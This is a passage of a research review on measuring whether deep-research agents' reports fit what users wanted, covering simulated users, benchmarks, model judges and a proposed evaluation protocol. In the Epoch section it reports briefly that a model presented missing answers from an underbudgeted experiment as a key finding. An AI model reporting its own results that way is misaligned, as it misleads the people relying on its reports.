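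GPT-5.5 then classified all 1,816 answers, labeling 97.9% as statements of preference and 2.1% as content that belongs in the report, such as a conclusion or a figure. The simulated user therefore probably didn't supply findings. But its preferences, such as what to emphasize and what to leave out, came from the document that the score uses as its target, so even an answer that states only a preference can reveal what would raise the score.

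Replacing GPT-5.1 with Gemini or Claude as the simulated user changed the overall scores by at most 1.1 points. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model's behavior, but all three had the same report and the same instructions to steer. In another test, the simulated user saw only a summary with 10% to 20% of its usual information, and scores fell by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The simulated user evidently needs few details to be helpful, but a summary still reveals the report's main focus, which the simulated user is instructed to steer toward.

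In the most relevant check, two people answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks:

| Condition | Overall score | Aspect coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 71.3 | 86.5 |
| With human answers | 76.8 | 90.2 |
| With simulated answers | 78.4 | 92.4 |

Human answers produced a gain of 5.5 points, about three-quarters of the 7.2-point gain from simulated answers. This supports the claim that questions help. With ten tasks, the difference between the human and simulated answers could easily be chance. The two people who answered didn't need these reports themselves, so the test can't show how well someone with a real need would have answered.

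### Cooperative users inflate the gain

Most experiments on clarifying questions rely on simulated users, and the paired design is especially sensitive to how those users behave. The simulator answers questions in only one of the two runs, so any unrealistic help it provides affects only that run's score and is counted as part of the gain. When researchers compare two ways of asking questions with the same simulator, at least some of its bias cancels out.

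*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The customer-service agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

The simulators made the work easier. They gave more details at once, such as a full name, email address, order number and date, whereas a real customer might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained more, while the simulators politely tried another approach.

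Fuller answers give the research agent a better brief from fewer questions, so this difference would inflate the measured gain from asking questions. A real manager might answer "the commercial ones, I guess" and leave the agent to work out the rest. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research tasks, and their participants were also playing a role.

Other studies suggest the same. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), agents' success rates fell substantially when simulated users were deliberately uncooperative. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues trained simulators on real conversations and found that these more realistic users made assistants look considerably worse.

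The bias isn't the same size for everyone. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent in retail tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks of varying difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulators but succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulators and 39% with people.

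The first of these differences arises partly because the researchers had sorted the tasks by success with simulators, and a task with 0% success can't do worse with people. Averaged over all 18 tasks, success was 50% with simulators and 45% with people. Among the people, it was 51% for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A gain measured with a simulator could therefore be about right for one group of users and too high for another.

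A strict simulator, such as the one in *Clarify-Then-Search*, can have the opposite effect and understate what some questions would gain.

### Users who know too much

Simulated users may also know more than the people they represent. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real users' replies with a simulator's in real ChatGPT conversations, at points where the assistant had just challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

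Whether the assistant was right had more effect on the simulator's replies. When the assistant endorsed an opinion that a model judge considered wrong, the simulator disputed it 58% of the time, even though its own character held that opinion. Real users did so 12% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

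Another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to disagreement more like people, but they pushed back much more often overall. This seems to conflict with the finding that simulators were polite in the customer-service tasks, though the two studies used different models, tasks and definitions. For a research agent, a simulated manager with expert knowledge might reject a plan that a real manager would have approved, which would inflate the gain from asking questions. Huang also found that simulators rarely leave a conversation, whereas a real user may never answer.

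Users may not have a preference in mind until something prompts it. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) studied interfaces that invite people to react to something on the screen. Participants rated 169 of the preferences they had expressed, and said that 63% had come from seeing the invitation and had not already been on their minds. The interface was designed to provoke preferences, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

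Most simulated users start with a complete list of what they want. *Beyond expert users* points out that the best strategy with such a user is to ask many questions at the beginning, since the user can answer anything. Tests with these simulators therefore overstate the gain from early questions. They also understate the gain from showing the user an outline or a first finding, because a fixed list doesn't change in response.

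Newer simulators try to correct this. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a simulated user can't state a wish before discovering it. For example, a user who wants a poem about an animal realizes that it should be a pet only after seeing a poem about a dog. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes shoppers who don't know about carbon-fiber plates in running shoes until the agent mentions a pair that has them.

### Users who change their minds

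The fixed list also makes simulated users more consistent than people. In *DRACULA*, 18 computer scientists returned to four of their own research requests after five months and chose again which steps the agent should take. Their new choices predicted the old ones with an F1 of 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. One no longer wanted an interpretation of a problem because they had become "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another dropped a request for basic definitions because they now planned to read the report themselves instead of sharing it.

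Few people change that much during a 30-minute run, but some revise their requirements. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) builds simulated software developers from records of real coding sessions, including a type called the "Mind Changer".

When the user in a test never changes their mind, early answers look too valuable because they remain correct to the end. Later checks look less valuable than they are because there is no new wish to discover. Scoring against a reference report adds to the problem. If the manager decides halfway through that data protection matters most, an agent that follows the new instruction moves away from the reference report and loses points.

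### Evidence from real users of research agents

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested a research agent with simulated and real users. The agent infers a researcher's interests from their papers, then suggests ways to tailor the report. A model judge given a simulated researcher's profile preferred the tailored suggestions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. In *DRACULA*, by the same group, real researchers selected 68% of the suggestions based on their papers but 82% of the generic ones.

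The judge's preference is unsurprising because it was given the same profile that had shaped the suggestions. The two tests aren't identical, but the result suggests that a simulated user built from a profile will overstate the benefit of fitting a report to that profile. In interviews, 21 real users pointed out nine kinds of flaw that the automatic tests had missed, such as overestimating the user's expertise. Model judges predicted these users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common rating would have.

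It is hard to tell in advance which simulators are good enough. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, such as abandoning the user's goal or favoring one agent. Four existing sets of tests detected from zero to six of the ten, and none detected the favoritism. Some overall scores rose when the simulator was told to approve broken work. The researchers' own tests detected all ten, but none of the six simulators they compared came first on every level of those tests.

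Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same. The human test in *IDRBench* covered only one of its seven models, so it cannot be used to check their ranking.

The paired design is harder to use with real people. A manager who has read the report from the run without questions knows more about the topic before the second run begins, so the two runs are no longer comparable. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by putting different people in each condition. Their results also show that satisfaction is a poor outcome to compare, because the people who answered questions were more satisfied but also accepted more of the faulty answers.

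## What existing benchmarks reveal about fit to the request

The scores developers publish usually come from a simpler test than a pair of runs. An agent receives one request, cannot ask the user questions, and writes one report, which a model judge grades. How well the score reflects the report's fit to its user depends on where the requests came from and who decided what a good report should contain.

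### Where the requests come from

Du, Xu and colleagues used real requests to choose the topics for *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), but not to write the tasks. They collected 96,147 queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that called for deep research and sorted them into 22 fields. Experts in each field then wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks, which are divided among the fields in the same proportions as those queries, and the team screened the tasks for clarity as well as difficulty. FINDER, IDRBench and UNDERSPEC-DR start from these tasks and lengthen or shorten them.

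*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, comes closer to real use. Perplexity sampled 1,000 English requests sent to its agent in September and October 2025. It chose requests where the user had given a thumbs-down or otherwise reacted badly, which it treated as a sign of difficulty. Some of those users were presumably unhappy because the agent had misunderstood what they wanted, so the sample probably contained many such failures.

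The next steps removed much of what could cause a report to miss what the user wanted. A language model rewrote each request to protect privacy and reduce ambiguity, then added details such as the user's profession, the output format and the countries to compare. A filter kept only tasks where several experts would agree on what a good answer looks like. One request began as a list of keywords about the industrial automation market, ending in "sales rep implications", and mentioned no country. The final version specifies Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, names Siemens and ABB, and requires practical implications for a sales rep. The paper describes the additions as reflecting users' implicit intent, but describes no step in which users confirmed them.

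*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 requests based on ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming. One person drafted each request, a second revised it with them, and a third made the final changes. In the paper's example, the draft is a misspelled question about whether social media is good or bad for us that includes the words "just tell me". The final version is an instruction to analyze social media's effects on key domains of society, with evidence for both sides of each. Whoever asked the original question might have been satisfied with a few paragraphs. The finished requests average 88 words, eleven times the length of the product manager's request.

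*Towards Personalized Deep Research* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PDR-Bench, a benchmark that pairs each of 50 tasks with five users, for a total of 250 pairs. The same request can therefore have a different right answer for each user. Specialists such as financial advisers and travel bloggers helped write the tasks, which cover areas of daily life such as careers and health care. Then 25 volunteers supplied real details about themselves and picked the tasks relevant to them.

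### Who decides what a good report contains

In DeepResearch Bench, a model judge decides, and it has only the request to go on. It weights four dimensions (comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability) and writes criteria for each. It then scores the report, S, alongside a reference report, S_ref, which Google's agent wrote in spring 2025. The final score is

100 × S / (S + S_ref)

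A report as good as the reference scores 50. If the reference earns 9 points and the report earns 8, the report scores 100 × 8 / (8 + 9) ≈ 47.

Du and colleagues define instruction-following as whether the report "closely follows the research topic and directly answers questions". The manager's unwanted survey does both, since its topic is deep research agents. The survey could even score higher than the comparison of commercial products that the manager wanted. This would happen if the judge also interpreted the request as being about academic methods and wrote criteria about architectures and training, and Google's agent may well have written the reference report on the same assumption. The instruction-following score is more useful for stated constraints, such as the word "commercial" in a request, because the judge can check the report against them.

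For *DRACO*, 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the criteria with help from a language model. Each task has an average of 39 criteria. About half concern factual accuracy, 22% breadth and depth, 14% presentation and 12% citations. Fit to the request has no separate category, but an off-target report would fail many of the factual criteria because it would lack the facts they require. The manager's survey would lose points this way only if the rewriting step had correctly added that the manager meant products.

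The criteria in ResearchRubrics also cover things that the request doesn't mention. People wrote all 2,593 criteria without drafts from a model. Sharma and colleagues classify 39% as implicit requirements, meaning points that a well-informed person would expect without asking for them. For example, a good explanation of a medical treatment mentions side effects or costs. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults such as false statements and off-topic tangents.

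A particular user may not want what any well-informed person would expect. An expert writing criteria for the manager's request might expect a report on deep research agents to explain ReAct and discuss reliability, but would expect it to include prices only if they had a buyer in mind.

### What the scores by category show

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity and broke down the failures by type of criterion. The ranges in the table cover the three agents and two grading methods.

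| Type of criterion | Share of all criteria | Share of failures in an average task |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | 39% | 45–49% |
| Explicit requirements | 28% | 24–29% |
| Combining information | 16% | 25–29% |
| Communication quality | 8% | 13–20% |
| Following instructions | 6% | 13–21% |
| References | 4% | 12–17% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because each type's average leaves out tasks with no criteria of that type.

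Implicit requirements caused the most failures, but they are also the most common type of criterion, and agents missed them only somewhat more often than their number would predict. In the paper's text, failures to meet implicit requirements and failures to combine information jointly account for 45% to 50% of all failures, but in its chart, implicit requirements alone account for about that share.

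Most of the implicit failures involved optional criteria, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that agents usually meet basic unstated expectations but miss finer ones. The benchmark can't show how common more basic failures are, such as a report on the wrong kind of product, because its requests are detailed enough to prevent most of them.

The researchers also labeled 17 requests as highly open-ended because they left at least three important factors unspecified. Google's agent scored 63% on these and 71% on fully specified requests. OpenAI's scored 65% and 70%, and Perplexity's did about equally well on both. But the open-ended requests were also the longest, averaging 130 words compared with 76 for the fully specified ones, so they may have been harder for reasons other than missing information.

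In DeepResearch Bench, agents differed less in instruction-following than in any other dimension. These scores from spring 2025 are now of historical interest:

| Agent | Comprehensiveness | Depth | Instruction-following | Readability | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 81% |
| OpenAI | 46.9 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 47.1 | 78% |
| Perplexity | 40.7 | 39.4 | 46.4 | 44.3 | 90% |
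| Grok | 38.0 | 35.4 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 84% |

The best and worst agents were 3 points apart on instruction-following and 13 on depth. The instruction-following gap was probably small because clear requests from experts leave little to misunderstand. Citation accuracy was a poor guide to instruction-following. OpenAI's agent had the least accurate citations of the four but the highest score for following instructions.

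Presentation seems to be the easiest category for agents. In *DRACO*, every system scored higher on presentation than on any other category. Google's agent, for example, scored 87% on presentation, 60% on breadth and depth, 55% on factual accuracy and 52% on citations. Good presentation is therefore weak evidence that a report is thorough, accurate or well cited.

### What a user profile adds

PDR-Bench gives each report separate scores out of 10 for personalization, quality and reliability. For personalization, a language model reads the request and the user's profile, then writes criteria for fit to the user's goals, choice of content, presentation and practical usefulness. The quality criteria don't depend on the profile. Reliability is the average of the share of cited claims that their sources support and the share of claims that have a citation.

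Liang and colleagues also varied what the agents knew about the user. The table shows the personalization scores.

| Agent | Request only | With past conversations and notes | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAgents (open source) | 6.17 | 6.53 | 6.78 |
| OpenAI's o3 Deep Research | 5.13 | 5.48 | 5.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 3.96 | 4.55 | 4.70 |

Adding a user profile raised the scores of all three agents, but by less than a point each. OAgents earned 91% of its final score without any information about the user, and that was still higher than the score of OpenAI's agent with a full profile. Much of the personalization score must therefore come from qualities that would suit almost any user. The gain from adding the profile is a better measure of personalization than the score itself.

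A profile lists fairly stable facts about a person, such as their profession, income, stage of life and interests. An agent can use them to choose the right level of difficulty or rule out options the user can't afford. A profile of the product manager would at least suggest that the reader makes decisions about products.

A user profile can't show the purpose of a particular request. A manager might want a comparison of products in March, to choose one for the team, and a survey of methods in June, to plan a rival product. The profile and even the wording of the request could be identical both times.

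PDR-Bench's scores have the same limitation. The volunteers chose their tasks, but a model wrote the criteria from their profiles rather than from their own accounts of what they wanted. The past conversations are less authentic than the profiles because professional annotators acted out the volunteers' daily use of a phone assistant. Such shortcuts are common in research on personalization. Balepur and colleagues found 17 studies that used simulated conversations and model judges, and only ten of them had checked whether the judges were reliable.

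### How an average hides an off-target report

Suppose a grader knows the manager wants to compare commercial products, and scores two reports out of 100 in four categories. The numbers are invented.

| | Academic survey | Product comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 95 | 65 |
| Readability | 90 | 70 |
| Depth | 85 | 60 |
| Fit to the manager's purpose | 10 | 85 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |

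The survey is almost useless to the manager, while the comparison is useful but needs better sources. Their averages are the same.

The problem can be even harder to see with a longer list of criteria. Suppose a rubric in the style of ResearchRubrics has one criterion with a weight of 5 for comparing commercial products, and 25 others with an average weight of 3. The maximum score is 5 + 25 × 3 = 80 points, so a report that fails only the product criterion scores 75 / 80 ≈ 94%. The survey would also fail any criteria about prices or data protection, so it would lose more points, depending on how many criteria happen to involve the manager's purpose. A long report can make up some of the loss by meeting more of the other criteria. In the 2025 version of their paper, Sharma and colleagues report correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for Google's and OpenAI's agents. They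 suggest that the longer reports mostly contained more relevant information.

In PDR-Bench's published results, OAgents and Google's agent similarly had almost the same overall score (6.64 and 6.58). But OAgents was much better at matching the user's goals (6.68 compared with 5.27), while its sources supported only 38% of its cited claims, compared with 84% for Google's agent. Readers can see these differences because Liang and colleagues publish the separate scores as well as the total.

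Sharma and colleagues make the same point about their own benchmark, where a report with a total score of 60% could have dangerous gaps in essential content or merely lack polish.

### Do model judges agree with people?

The answer depends heavily on what they are judging.

| Benchmark | What judge and people compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Which of two reports is better overall | 71% |
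| ResearchRubrics | Whether a report meets a criterion | F1 of 0.72–0.76 |
| PDR-Bench | Which of two reports is better on a criterion | 43% |

For DeepResearch Bench, three experts scored the reports of four agents on each of 50 Chinese tasks. The experts agreed with one another 68% of the time, and the judge agreed with them about as often. Without the generated criteria and the reference report, the judge agreed with the experts 59% of the time.

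ResearchRubrics measures agreement with F1, averaged over the possible verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement. F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when graders could also choose "partially satisfied". The paper gives no separate F1 for implicit criteria, but they accounted for 35% to 41% of the disagreements, close to their 39% share of all criteria. The judge was therefore about as reliable on implicit criteria as on the rest. This makes sense, because the difficult part is knowing which criteria to write. Once an expert has written "mentions side effects", checking a report for it is easy.

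Language models may be less good at writing criteria. When Sharma and colleagues had a model reword the experts' criteria and add qualifiers and examples, agreement between judges and people fell by about 0.2. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement slightly. The experiment tested rewording rather than writing criteria from scratch, but it is a reason for caution about DeepResearch Bench and PDR-Bench, where a model writes all the criteria.

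The 43% for PDR-Bench, the benchmark most concerned with individual users, is low. Random guessing would give 50% if there were no ties, though ties could explain some of the shortfall. The judge's ratings also differed from people's by an average of 1.4 points out of 10, about twice the largest gain from adding a profile. Errors in single ratings may cancel out over many reports, but the check covered only 15 requests and two agents, too few to show whether they do.

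*DRACO* gives no figures for its internal comparison with human graders, but it does compare three model judges. The leading system scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes the ranking as stable, and the top four places were the same with all three judges. Lower down, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5 points below OpenAI's o3 agent with Gemini as the judge, but 9 points above it with Claude Sonnet.

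All these comparisons test whether a model grades as people do when both lack information about what the user had in mind. The model and the people could agree perfectly and still both approve the manager's survey. *LifeSearch* compares total scores with people's rankings of whole reports. This can reveal a missing criterion, but only if those people know what the user needed.

### The latest scores

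*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), by the LongCat team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has the most recent results found for several products. It compares the team's own agent with those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. LongCat's DeepResearch Bench run dates from September 14, 2026.

| Benchmark | Best score in the original paper | Best of the three products in 2026 | LongCat in 2026 |
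|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 48.9 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| ResearchRubrics | 67.7 | 74.2 | 79.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | – | 48.2 | 51.4 |

DeepResearch Bench II, a successor to DeepResearch Bench, takes its criteria from articles by experts. On the original DeepResearch Bench, these agents now score above 50, which means the judge rates their reports higher than the reference reports from 2025. The judge has also changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5, so some of the 6-point rise may not be real progress.

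LongCat's training data included research tasks with rubrics, and some rubrics contained implicit requirements like those in ResearchRubrics. Its lead on that benchmark may partly reflect practice at predicting what experts generally expect. That skill is useful, but it wouldn't help the agent determine which of two reasonable reports the manager wanted.

The latest DRACO scores found are from February 2026. Perplexity's agent scored highest, with 70.5%, on what is Perplexity's own benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools scored 59.8%, Google's agent 59.0% and OpenAI's o3 agent 52.1%. The latest PDR-Bench scores found are the personalization scores from Luo and colleagues' 2026 tests of IntentRL.

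### Complete requests or realistic ones?

There are good reasons to test agents on complete requests. If a request has several reasonable readings, an agent's score depends partly on whether it guesses the one the grader had in mind. A complete request gives every agent the same target and makes it easier for experts to agree on the criteria. It also avoids the need for a simulated user, who may be too helpful or know too much.

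However, these benchmarks test agents under unusually favorable conditions. Perplexity's researchers found that people got better results from its agent when they gave more context at the start, and *DRACO* adds such context to its tasks. The paper acknowledges that this risks overspecifying tasks and losing the natural variety of real requests. It also notes that a single-turn benchmark can't test whether an agent asks relevant questions.

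Complete requests seem adequate for ranking agents by how well they research a clear question, but they are a poor basis for choosing an agent for people who write short requests and are willing to answer questions. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, removing details from the requests hardly changed the order of the three agents. In IDRBench, GPT-5.1 fell from a narrow first place to third when agents could ask questions.

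The 1,000 requests that DRACO started from could show more about intent failures than the 100 finished tasks, because each came with a sign that the user was dissatisfied. To protect privacy, an automated system did all the processing, and no analyst saw the original requests.

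## Building a measure of fit to intent

A team that runs its own deep-research agent can read its users' actual requests and ask them what they wanted, if they agree. The five steps below combine methods from several studies, and nobody appears to have tested them all together.

1. Collect real requests and leave them unedited, with their typos and missing details. Wen and colleagues did this on a small scale with three researchers.
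2. Before the requester sees a report, have them write down its purpose, the limits that apply and what would make them accept it. Experts have written criteria for other people's requests, as in *ResearchRubrics*, but having people do it for their own research requests appears to be untested.
3. Run the agent on the request exactly as the user typed it, and save the search log and any questions and answers. This is routine in research on agents.
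4. Score sourcing and fit separately. Wen and colleagues did so, as did the team behind PDR-Bench, though both used model judges.
5. Have the requester decide whether the report fits. Balepur and colleagues tested part of this step when they collected satisfaction ratings from real users, which model judges failed to predict.

### What to ask before the reader sees a report

A short form is enough for the second step. The product manager might write:

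- **Purpose:** choose a research product for a team of twelve by the end of the month.
- **Limits:** only products on sale now, and only vendors that can store data in Europe.
- **Acceptance:** the report compares at least four products on price and data protection, and takes less than 20 minutes to read.

The manager should send the request before seeing the form. Seeing the form first would make them think about their needs, and they would probably type something more specific than "give me a report about deep research agents". The test would then not show how the agent handles ordinary requests. A run takes several minutes, so the manager can fill in the form while waiting.

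If the agent asks clarifying questions, it is harder to decide whether the manager should fill in the form first. A manager who has just filled it in has the answers ready and will reply better than an ordinary user would. But if the questions come first, they may influence the form. For instance, the manager may list price only because the agent mentioned it. A team could randomize the order and check whether the results differ.

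### Why the requester should judge fit

Some evaluations use a third party in place of the client. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and aims to measure how often a paying client would accept the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's version, and they judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good on 15.8% of projects. This method relies on the professional having understood what the client wanted. An expert hired to answer the manager's request might also have written an academic survey, and the evaluators would count the agent's survey as a success.

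Requesters have biases of their own. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate research ideas that language models had derived from their papers. The 6,749 who took part favored ideas that resembled their own and valued probability over novelty. A requester might similarly reject a sound report because they dislike its conclusion. It is therefore better to ask requesters "Could you choose a product with this?" than "Is this a good report?"

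Model judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, and having a model adopt a scientist's persona barely helped. A model trained on the ratings beat the best existing models by up to 27%. A team that has collected thousands of judgments from its own users might be able to automate some of the grading the same way.

A judge's standard can also drop from one report to the next. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition. He wrote down what he was looking for beforehand, but a script later showed that his standard had dropped by three-quarters of a level. This is one person's experience, but presenting reports in random order is an easy way to keep such a drop from favoring one version of the agent.

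Someone other than the requester should check the sources, since the requester may not notice a false claim. A requester who does notice one may also give the report a lower score for fit, so the team should ask requesters to judge fit as if every claim were true.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI grades models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. This began with its *how close is ai to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do his work. The agents failed all the tasks he chose.

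Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt with no human help.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which Epoch published in November, covers the latest round. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

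Some of the failures in these tests were failures to match what the user wanted. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a chart that Claude Fable 5.1 made in October. The model had received many examples of Epoch's style, but its chart was too crowded to be useful. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The model could have inferred Epoch's preference from the examples without asking.

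Other failures seem to come from a lack of skill. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Asking Epoch what it wanted would probably not have prevented the mistake. Mantell and Stewart report that models in the same round were weak at designing informative experiments, which also looks like a lack of skill. The models were weak at interpreting results too, but this is harder to classify because which results matter depends partly on what the reader needs.

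Epoch's averages combine both kinds of failure, so they are not intent failure rates. Epoch's staff are closer to the requester than an outside evaluator would be, but Hong and colleagues do not say whether the person who needed each piece of work also graded it. The models also could not ask a colleague for help, as a new employee would, so some failures of fit may have been avoidable.

In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would still reject or revise such work, which is a good reason to ask requesters for a yes-or-no decision as well as a score. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work, a decision that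 is stronger evidence of fit than a score.

### A worked example with 200 reports

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people each submit four requests to an agent that never asks questions. A checker takes a random sample of cited claims from each report and calls the report well sourced if the sources fully support at least 80% of the sampled claims. The team has to choose this threshold in advance, because the results depend on it. The requesters then decide whether each report fits what they wanted.

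| | Fits | Misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well sourced | 98 | 42 | 140 |
| Poorly sourced | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| **Total** | **134** | **66** | **200** |

The 42 well-sourced reports that miss are the intent failures. As a share of all well-sourced reports, they make up p = 42 / 140 = 30%. The approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 140) = 0.30 ± 0.076

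The true rate is therefore probably between 22% and 38%.

This formula treats the 140 judgments as independent, but each person made 2.8 of them on average, and a demanding person may reject every report they get. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1 + 1.8 × 0.2 = 1.36, and the interval widens to 21% to 39%. For the same number of reports, a team learns more if each request comes from a different person.

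If the team checked only the citations, it would approve 42 reports that their users can't use and reject 36 that cover what the user wanted. It would approve nearly two-thirds of the reports that don't cover what the user wanted.

### Failures avoided per question

To test whether asking questions helps, the team can then collect another 600 requests and randomly assign 200 to each of three policies. For a fair comparison, it should also randomly assign requests to the fourth policy, the agent that never asks, and run all four over the same period.

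| Policy | Questions asked | Reports that miss | Failures avoided | Avoided per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 66 | – | – |
| Ask one question when unsure | 80 | 42 | 24 | 0.30 |
| Always ask one question | 200 | 36 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Always ask three questions | 600 | 33 | 33 | 0.055 |

The table counts every report that misses, whether it is well sourced or not. Asking questions may change which reports pass the sourcing check, so comparing only the ones that pass could mean comparing different kinds of request. A request also has to stay in the count if its user never answers, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by driving away people with difficult requests.

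The number of failures avoided per additional question is more useful than the averages. Always asking one question takes 120 more questions than asking only when unsure and avoids only six more failures, or one for every 20 additional questions. Going from one question to three avoids one more failure for every 133 additional questions.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many points a question loses. In the earlier product manager example, the wrong report lost 80 points and asking a question lost 10, so a question has to avoid at least 10 / 80 = 0.125 failures on average to be worth asking. The 80 questions that the agent asked when unsure avoid 0.30 failures each, well above that threshold, while the next 120 avoid only 0.05 each.

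These estimates are rough, however, because each policy was tested on only 200 requests. The share of reports that miss what the user wanted falls from 33% to 21% when the agent asks questions if unsure. The 95% confidence interval for this 12-point difference runs from about 3 to 21 points, so each question could avoid between 0.08 and 0.52 failures. The team would need about 2,700 requests per policy to reliably detect the 3-point difference between asking when unsure and always asking one question. A small team can find out whether asking helps a lot, but probably not which of two similar policies is better.

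### When reading changes what people want

People often discover what they want by reading. The manager might list price and data protection on the form, learn from the report that some products limit users to a few runs per day, and decide that these limits matter most. The report then meets every criterion on the form but no longer satisfies the manager.

The team can measure how often this happens by scoring each report against the written criteria as well. A colleague can do this without knowing whether the requester accepted the report. The 140 well-sourced reports in the example might divide as follows:

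| | Accepted after reading | Rejected after reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met all written criteria | 84 | 21 | 105 |
| Failed at least one | 14 | 21 | 35 |
| **Total** | **98** | **42** | **140** |

Under the written criteria, 35 of the 140 reports (25%) miss what the user wanted, compared with 42 (30%) under the requesters' final decisions. These totals are close, but the two methods give different results for 35 reports, so comparing only the totals would hide most of the difference.

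When the requester rejected a report that met the criteria, as happened with 21 reports, they may have forgotten to write something down, developed a new need while reading, or disliked the conclusion. To tell these cases apart, the team can ask what was missing and whether the requester could have named it at the start. If the manager always needed prices but forgot to put them on the form, a good question could have revealed that. If the manager began to want generous usage limits only after reading about them, no initial question about preferences would have revealed that need, though the agent could have shown an early finding and asked for a reaction. The answers are not fully reliable, because people may believe afterward that they had wanted something all along.

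The 14 accepted reports that failed a criterion are also ambiguous. The criterion may have been unimportant, or the report may have persuaded the requester that they didn't need it. The requester may also have overlooked the problem, as many participants did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Showing the requester the failed criterion and asking whether they still accept the report would distinguish an oversight from a change of mind.

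People may fill in the same form differently on another day, so some of the gap doesn't come from reading the report. To measure this, the team could have a random group fill in the form twice before seeing a report. If 10% of their criteria change, only changes beyond 10% are likely to come from reading.

The written criteria are better for measuring whether the agent understood the initial need, because the report cannot influence them. The final decisions are a better guide to whether people got something they could use. A large gap between the two suggests that the team should work on outlines and early findings rather than on more questions at the start.

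### Signals from live products

Asking people to fill in forms is expensive, so a team will want to use signals its product already records. Each signal can indicate that a report missed the user's intent, but it can also have other causes.

| Signal | How an intent failure could cause it | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded repeat request | The user adds a detail that the agent lacked. | The run crashed, the sources were poor, or the report gave the user a new idea. |
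| Abandoned report | The first page shows that the subject is wrong. | The summary answered the question, or the user ran out of time. |
| Edits | The user deletes whole sections or adds a missing one. | The user corrects facts, changes the style or shortens the report for someone else. |
| Follow-up question | The user asks about something central that the report barely covers. | A good report made the user curious. |
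| Thumbs-down | The report answers the wrong question. | The report contained errors, took too long or reached an unwelcome conclusion. |

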